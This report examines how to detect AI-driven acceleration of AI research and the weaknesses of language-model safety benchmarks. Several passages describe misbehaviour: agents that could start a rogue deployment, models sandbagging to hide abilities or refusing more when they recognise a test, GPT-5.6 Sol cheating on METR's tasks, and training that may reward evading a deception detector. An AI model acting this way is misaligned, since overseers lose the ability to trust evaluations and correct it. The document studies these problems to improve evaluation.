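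METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. Its evidence on ability included six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information about how the companies used their agents. The agents completed software projects that take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but they did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. A time horizon based on well-defined software tasks would not have shown this difference, which matters a great deal for both rogue deployments and research.

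The companies could not veto the report, but they could redact private information or leave the project without a public announcement. METR also says it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were not solidly defensible or particularly relevant. These concessions probably made the access possible, but they mean readers have to trust METR's judgement about what it left out.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the update, which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of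 the designs useful, and models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Researchers need to recognise which ideas are worth pursuing, so AI could become very good at METR's original tasks and still speed up research less than its time horizon suggests.

### A break in the trend

Another way to detect automated research is to look for its result, which should be faster progress. Anterola and colleagues propose a procedure in three steps:

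1. Score each model. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, because it stays useful as long as some of those benchmarks remain unsaturated.
2. Fit a line to a company's scores over a fixed period in the past. Its slope, r₀, is the normal rate of progress.
3. Compare the company's latest leading model with one from at least three months earlier, and divide the rate of improvement between them by r₀. A ratio of 5 or more crosses the threshold.

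The period in step two has to stay fixed. If analysts kept adding new models to the baseline, a gradual acceleration would raise the baseline too, and they might never see a break.

OpenAI's safety policy sets a threshold at AI that produces a new generation of models five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's policy sets its threshold at double the normal rate. Anterola and colleagues show that the two thresholds can imply the same amount of extra progress. Five times the normal pace for three months adds (5 − 1) × 3 = 12 months of progress beyond the trend, and double the pace for a year adds (2 − 1) × 12 = 12 months.

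They applied the test to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. Its score was 161, compared with 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier:

r = (161 − 145) / 134 × 365 = 43.6 points a year

The baseline, from two older Claude models, was 16.4 points a year. The ratio is therefore 2.66, well short of 5. Anterola and colleagues read the scores off a chart, so the scores are slightly imprecise. If each score could be off by one point, the ratio could be anywhere from about 2.1 to 3.4, which is still below 5.

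The test has a practical advantage over a capability threshold, because a benchmark can miss part of what matters and still show whether progress has sped up. This works only if the part it misses improves at a similar rate to the part it measures. METR's results on judgement suggest it might not, in which case the index would exaggerate the acceleration.

The two thresholds are also equivalent only in total extra progress. A company that progressed at twice its normal pace for ten years would gain ten extra years of progress without ever crossing a threshold of five times the normal pace. Anterola and colleagues intend their threshold as a minimum that every company should accept, and a company could adopt a stricter one. But a sustained doubling of pace seems at least as plausible as a sudden jump to five times the pace, and a minimum that can't detect it leaves out a large part of the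 risk.

### How long a break must last

An analyst who wants to act early has to tell a real break from errors in the scores. Suppose an index normally rises 16 points a year, and each model's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of √2 × 2 = 2.83 points. To limit false alarms to 2.5 percent of comparisons and still have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real break, the analyst needs the extra progress to reach 2.8 of these standard deviations, or 7.9 points. If progress runs at k times its normal pace, this takes

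7.9 / ((k − 1) × 16) years.

The table shows how many months the extra progress would have taken at the old pace. The last column assumes that the developer needs three more months to introduce stronger safeguards.

| Pace of progress | Months until detection | Extra progress at detection | Extra progress when safeguards are ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times normal | 11.9 | 5.9 months | 7.4 months |
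| 2 times normal | 5.9 | 5.9 months | 8.9 months |
| 3 times normal | 3.0 | 5.9 months | 11.9 months |
| 5 times normal | 1.5 | 5.9 months | 17.9 months |

A faster break is easier to see, so the analyst detects it sooner, but by then AI is always about six months ahead of the previous trend. The last column differs because progress continues at the new pace while the developer responds. Preparing the safeguards in advance is therefore most useful when the break is fastest.

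An analyst who accepts false alarms in 16 percent of comparisons can detect a doubling after about four months instead of six. If the errors are twice as large, detection takes twice as long, so confirming a doubling takes about a year. The example also assumes the analyst knows the normal rate exactly. With errors of 2 points, a rate calculated from two models a year apart has a standard error of about 18 percent, so small accelerations are even harder to detect than the table implies.

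Anterola and colleagues point out that any such test is also backward-looking. A new model's score reflects research that people did before they had the model to help them, so the pace may already have risen again by the time the analyst measures it.

### Anthropic's doubling yardstick

In the April 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anterola and colleagues quote, the threshold is met when two conditions hold. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant contributions from AI. It must also be plausible that the doubling is substantially due to automated research or engineering rather than more staff or computing power.

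Doubling the rate of progress means making as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise make in two. If compute and better algorithms normally contribute a factor of three each per year, the company's usual annual gain is ninefold, and at double the rate it would be 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough to double the rate of progress. The measure also compares the observed rate with the rate there would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

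From August to October 2026, METR investigated Anthropic's pace of progress, using staff interviews and the company's data on training, computing power and the results of unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the findings, which METR published on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and attributed about 80 percent of it to AI, again with a lot of uncertainty.

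*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic had apparently already crossed its threshold. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves its successors.) Whether that is right depends on how one interprets the measure. If AI caused 80 percent of an increase from 1 to 1.9, the pace would have risen to 1.18 without AI. The observed pace is 1.9 / 1.18 = 1.6 times that, which is less than a doubling. However, AI may have helped somewhat during the earlier period too, which would make the true ratio higher. The policy also covers a doubling that Anthropic expects, and METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress over the next year.

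A year at 1.9 times the earlier pace would fall far short of the five-times threshold, even though it would add about 11 months of progress, almost as much as the 12 months the threshold implies.

METR warned that the index, which covers tasks that are easy to check, may overstate the real improvement, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore can't properly check the 80 percent figure, which determines whether the second part of the yardstick applies.

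They would also have noticed the acceleration later. Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model had estimated the pace at 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models. Thezvi notes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump at Mythos. A regulator that relies on public scores would have to add the time between a model's completion and its release to the delays in the table.

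### The share of research that AI leads

Anthropic also publishes a more direct measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. The company reports that this share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. It acknowledges that it used its own models to rate the work. The models might rate their own contributions generously, and a newer model might apply the same definition differently from an older one, so part of the rise could come from how the models rate it.

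A rising share doesn't translate directly into faster research. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the other 74 percent took as long as before, research would go 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. That is well below METR's estimate of the acceleration, but the two are compatible if AI also helps with work that people lead. Anthropic's staff told METR that this kind of help was still the main way AI advanced their research. The share could also rise without any acceleration, for instance if researchers gave Claude many minor experiments they would not otherwise have run.

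Other evidence from inside companies conflicts more sharply. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these estimates very little weight, because employees answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI to argue that the tasks AI completes in their real work are far shorter than benchmark trends imply. At 80 percent reliability, the length of the tasks that AI handled inside OpenAI also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart would suggest.

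Naam's data and METR's investigation concern different companies, and Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic because the company has published less detail. They also measure different things. AI could speed up research considerably by completing many short tasks, even if it fails at long ones. METR says that converting a time horizon into a research speed-up would require knowing how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the results and doing the rest of the work themselves.

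The obvious way to measure how much AI speeds up research is a randomised trial that compares researchers' speed with and without it. METR has run such trials with software developers, but its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February describes the method as now unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and did not want to risk having to do it without AI. The trial therefore lost many of the cases in which AI probably helped most. Developers had also begun to run several AI agents at once, so the time they took to finish one task was no longer a good measure of how much they got done.

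## Safety benchmarks for language models

Safety benchmarks usually measure what an AI system will do, such as whether it refuses to help with a crime, whereas Cybench and METR's software tasks measure what a system can do. One safety benchmark is HarmBench, which is part of the public leaderboard HELM Safety. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. About half of its 400 prompts ask directly for something harmful, a quarter put the request inside a longer scenario, and a quarter ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. Two language models grade each answer, and the average grade is the score.

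### From a refusal rate to harm

Suppose a model refuses 95 percent of the harmful prompts in a benchmark. A developer who concludes that the model will do little harm has to assume that the graders recognised harmful answers, that the prompts resemble what dangerous people ask, and that the model behaves the same way outside the test. The developer also needs to know what people could do with the answers to the other 5 percent. If a search engine gives the same instructions, the model adds little. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) complain in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that evaluators rarely make this comparison.

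Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, try to fill in one missing step, which is how often people make each kind of request. They take the frequencies from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot queries, and calculate

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of queries in the category.

For Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, this gives:

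| Category | Refusal rate | Share of queries | Unrefused, per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The model fails about nine times as often on sexual content as on self-harm, but the estimated exposure is about a thousand times as high. This estimate assumes the model refuses real requests as often as benchmark requests, although many real requests are probably milder. Exposure also doesn't measure harm, since one bad answer about self-harm may do more harm than a thousand about sex.

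Yu and colleagues work through a copyright example all the way to dollars. GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6 percent of HarmBench's copyright requests when they came with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards. About 1 percent of WildChat queries contain a known jailbreak pattern. There is roughly one copyright lawsuit for every 500 takedown notices, and a typical award is $31,600. A service with 3.65 million queries a year could then expect to pay

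3,650,000 × 0.01 × 0.006 × 0.002 × $31,600 ≈ $14,000 a year.

Awards range from about $345 to $2.9 million, so award size alone could change the result by a factor of about ninety in either direction. The calculation also assumes that every jailbreak is a copyright request and that the copyright owner notices every failure. It is more useful for showing which inputs are guesses than for predicting the amount owed.

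Weighting by exposure can also change what a comparison between models means. Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark of mental-health conversations with American teenagers. For suicide attempts that cause injury, they estimated that OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol had 14 times the potential harm of Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5, although both models gave inadequate answers 12.5 percent of the time. The total was higher because OpenAI has a much larger share of users; its model's estimated harm per conversation was about a third lower. A regulator might want the total, while a parent choosing a chatbot would want the figure per conversation.

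### What 210 benchmarks test

These calculations are meant to correct faults that Yu and colleagues found in a review of 210 safety benchmarks. They searched a preprint library and papers from machine-learning, language and fairness conferences for "benchmark" together with terms such as "safety", "bias" or "red teaming". They then read the abstracts to confirm that each paper introduced a safety benchmark. They classified the benchmarks in batches until they stopped finding new patterns, at about 160, and continued to 210 as a check. Two researchers first tried the categories on ten items and compared answers. The team then divided the work, and a second person checked each classification.

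Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81 percent) test only predefined risks, mostly with fixed prompts. Another 33 look for new examples of an expected risk, for instance by automatically rewriting prompts until one gets past the safeguards. Five cover problems that machine-learning researchers know well but safety testers overlook, such as inputs unlike the training data. Only two look for behaviour nobody had anticipated.

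The review also found that 166 benchmarks (79 percent) rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates, which count a rude joke and a recipe for nerve gas as equal failures. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

Yu and colleagues say that the exact counts indicate trends rather than precise measurements. The 81 percent is also partly unavoidable, because a fixed test that anyone can repeat has to specify its risks in advance. Only 72 of the benchmarks state which risks they leave out, which is a fault that is easier to avoid.

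The review's proposals come largely from safety engineering. It recommends that benchmark designers list known blind spots, combine the likelihood of each failure with its severity, and record the exact model version and settings. It also recommends that they search more openly for new failures and revise their tests using evidence from real use. Yu and colleagues also suggest adding a safety margin, because they regard a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use.

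That last claim is doubtful in general. Most ordinary queries are harmless, unlike benchmark prompts, which are designed to be harmful. Under the exposure formula, a 19.4 percent failure rate on sexual content becomes about 1.2 percent of all queries. The claim is more plausible for determined attackers, who can keep trying prompts that the benchmark doesn't contain.

### Separating safety from general ability

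An evaluator without outcome data can still check whether a safety score merely tracks how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues did this for 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* (2024). They collected each model's scores on 12 ability benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics and medicine, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination on which the models differed most. This combined score accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the 12 scores. They calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, orienting the safety scores so that higher always meant safer.

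| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Answers correctly when the text settles the matter | 0.77 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists jailbreaks that people have written | −0.31 |
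| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoids stereotypes when the text doesn't settle the matter | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general ability. A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher scores on these benchmarks as progress on safety, a practice the researchers call safetywashing.

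If a benchmark's scores correlate highly with general ability, they add little to an ordinary ability test, and the problem may shrink without special work on safety. The benchmark may still be valid, since more capable models may really repeat fewer misconceptions. A strong negative correlation has a similar drawback. The weapons test ranks models in almost exactly the reverse order of an ability test, so its scores indicate danger but are little help in judging whether a particular developer has reduced it.

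The scoring formula alone can create the correlation. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, and one common measure of it is the Brier score, for which lower is better. If a model always states the same confidence that its answer is right, a simple version is

Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

Suppose model A is right 90 percent of the time but claims 80 percent confidence, while model B is right 60 percent of the time and claims 60 percent. B is perfectly calibrated, but A does better on the Brier measure, where lower is better, scoring 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 against B's 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. The first term in each sum measures miscalibration. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier measure had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on language models, while a measure that keeps only the first term had a correlation of 0.20.

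Later work supports the warning but makes individual correlations look less reliable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues tested up to 22 models on four benchmarks for AI agents, which can use tools and act. One of these, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if records of agents' actions are unsafe. Its headline score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The share of harmless records that a model identified correctly had a correlation with MMLU of 0.85 across the first nine models, but only 0.16 once more models were included.

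The 2024 study also has a small sample of models. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.40 as low. With 26 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.40 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0 to 0.7, and models from the same developer aren't independent. The correlations around 0.8 are much more reliable than the division between low and moderate ones.

A later study supports the result for BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models and found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. They add that BBQ is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases. BBQ's creators had presented its clear questions as a contrast to its ambiguous ones, but Ren and colleagues found that developers quoted accuracy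 on the clear questions as a safety result.

### Whether the tasks represent the thing named

A score can be independent of general ability and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept in its name, such as bias or the tendency to refuse harmful requests. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks of all kinds. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half of the articles gave a contested definition of their concept or none, and slightly under half gave neither an argument nor evidence that the test measured it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

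Researchers can check construct validity by testing whether benchmarks for the same concept rank models in the same order. Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. Some of them may be bad tests, or a label such as "bias" may cover several different things. Sometimes benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same concept.

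Agent benchmarks also rank models differently. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ranked twelve models on four benchmarks and found agreement of 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings), which is no better than chance. The benchmarks cover different dangers, so this disagreement doesn't invalidate any of them, but a developer can't use one as a general safety score. Wang and colleagues found better agreement between two tests that covered nearly the same behaviour. After adjusting for general knowledge, a test of whether agents complete harmful tasks had a correlation of 0.72 with a separate jailbreak test, though with only 19 models the plausible range was 0.17 to 0.97.

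Stewart and colleagues tested whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests explains models' results on HarmBench. They chose it from four datasets in HELM Safety that might measure this tendency, because the other three were saturated, with average pass rates between 92 and 94 percent. If a single tendency explained the results, one number per model, together with the difficulty and other features of each prompt, should predict which prompts the model passes. They withheld a fifth of the 81 models' results and tried to predict them. The best predictor with one number per model assigned the actual results a typical probability of 72 percent, compared with 77 percent for a predictor with separate numbers for direct requests, requests inside scenarios and copyright requests.

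That is a modest improvement, but an average over different tendencies can hide large differences between models. Suppose one model passes all 100 copyright prompts and 179 of the other 298 prompts that Stewart and colleagues analysed, while another fails every copyright prompt and passes 279 of the others. Both score 70 percent, but the first fails 40 percent of the other prompts and the second fails only 6 percent.

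Evaluators can also ask what score a system would get without making any distinction between safe and unsafe. R-Judge's headline score, called F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. In R-Judge, 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7 percent of the time, so

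F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.690.

This beats five of the 21 real models that Wang and colleagues scored. A refusal test has the same weakness, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. The remedy in both cases is to include harmless examples and report the two kinds of error separately.

### Familiar tests and models that recognise them

A benchmark that works at first can become less reliable once developers train models to score well on it. A model trained on similar prompts may learn to refuse harmful requests in general, or only requests worded like those in the test. The score rises either way, which is how Goodhart's law usually affects benchmarks. Test questions can also enter the training data by accident because developers collect so much text from the internet.

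Evaluators may learn little from a familiar test. Wang and colleagues tried a role-play jailbreak published in 2023 on 22 models, and 11 refused every harmful request. When they averaged the results over three published jailbreaks, no model had a perfect score. Anyone who used only the role-play jailbreak would have concluded that half the models were immune to jailbreaks. The study didn't establish why that jailbreak had become so weak.

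A model can also behave differently because it recognises a test, even if it has never seen the questions. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models can deliberately underperform to hide dangerous abilities. A model could also refuse more often when it seems to be under evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tasks shows that a model can act on how evaluators will score it, but it does not show how often models recognise a safety test.

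An invented example shows how much recognition could matter. Suppose a model refuses 98 percent of harmful requests when it takes them for a test and 60 percent otherwise. If it recognises 90 percent of the benchmark's prompts, its score is

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60% = 94.2%.

If the model mistakes only 5 percent of real requests for tests, it refuses 61.9 percent of all real requests. Repeating the benchmark would give the same misleading score. Prompts taken from real conversations should be harder to recognise as tests. Yu and colleagues recommend them for a related reason, that they represent real use better, though collecting them raises privacy problems.

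### Keeping some measures out of training

Developers can protect a measure by not training on it. Suppose a developer trains a model to trigger a deception detector less often. The model could become more honest, or it could deceive in ways the detector misses, and the training rewards both equally. If the developer never trains on the detector, nothing specifically rewards evading it, so a fall in detections is better evidence of honesty.

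A measure can lose this protection even if it never enters the training data. Suppose a secret test misses an unsafe model 20 percent of the time. If the developer changes the model after each failure and tries again, and the changes never fix the real problem, the chance that the model passes within five attempts is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%,

assuming that the errors are independent. The developer has then selected for passing the test without ever training on it. Limiting the number of attempts helps, as does keeping a second measure for the final decision.

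Holding a measure back also has drawbacks. The developer gives up a training signal that might have fixed a real fault, and may have to delay a model's release while it looks for another repair. Secret questions are harder for outsiders to criticise. Stewart and colleagues could discover what HarmBench's score combines only because HELM Safety publishes results for each prompt. Replacing leaked questions is expensive and makes scores from different years harder to compare.

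A compromise is to train on some prompts and hold back others for testing, but a random split mainly tests whether the model can handle more prompts of the same kind. Holding back an entire kind of prompt is a harder test. For example, a developer could train the model to refuse direct harmful requests, then check whether it also refuses harmful requests hidden in longer scenarios.

### What benchmarks are good for

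Benchmarks remain useful despite these flaws because they are fast, repeatable and much cheaper than trials with people. A developer can run the same prompts after every change to a model and find out within hours whether a fault has returned.

A benchmark can also prove that a fault exists even if it is not a good measure of overall safety. Li and colleagues report that GPT-4o completed 48 to 55 percent of the harmful tasks in the agent benchmark AgentHarm without a jailbreak. This shows that the model carried out harmful tasks, though critics can dispute what the percentage implies about harm in the world.

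Passing a safety benchmark is much weaker evidence than failing one. If a model passes 400 randomly chosen prompts without a failure, its true failure rate on prompts of that kind could be as high as 0.75 percent, with 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a service that receives a million such requests a day would have 7,500 failures a day. The calculation does not apply to other kinds of request, or to a model that recognised the test.

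Vaccaro and colleagues want to combine cheap benchmarks with occasional human trials. They would measure uplift directly for some models, fit a regression of uplift on benchmark scores, and use it to estimate uplift for new versions. They would also run spot checks, and another full trial when the predicted uplift crossed a limit. This resembles how medical statisticians test surrogates across past trials, and it would face the same difficulty with a new type of system. There are also still very few uplift trials to fit the regression to.

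Direct trials often need proxies too, because researchers can't ask people to build real weapons. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking whether performance on a safe task predicts performance on similar tasks, and give an R² above 0.25 on new data as an example of a sufficient standard. That is lenient by medical standards, since tumour shrinkage would have passed with its median R² of 0.33 for predicting effects on survival in advanced colorectal cancer.
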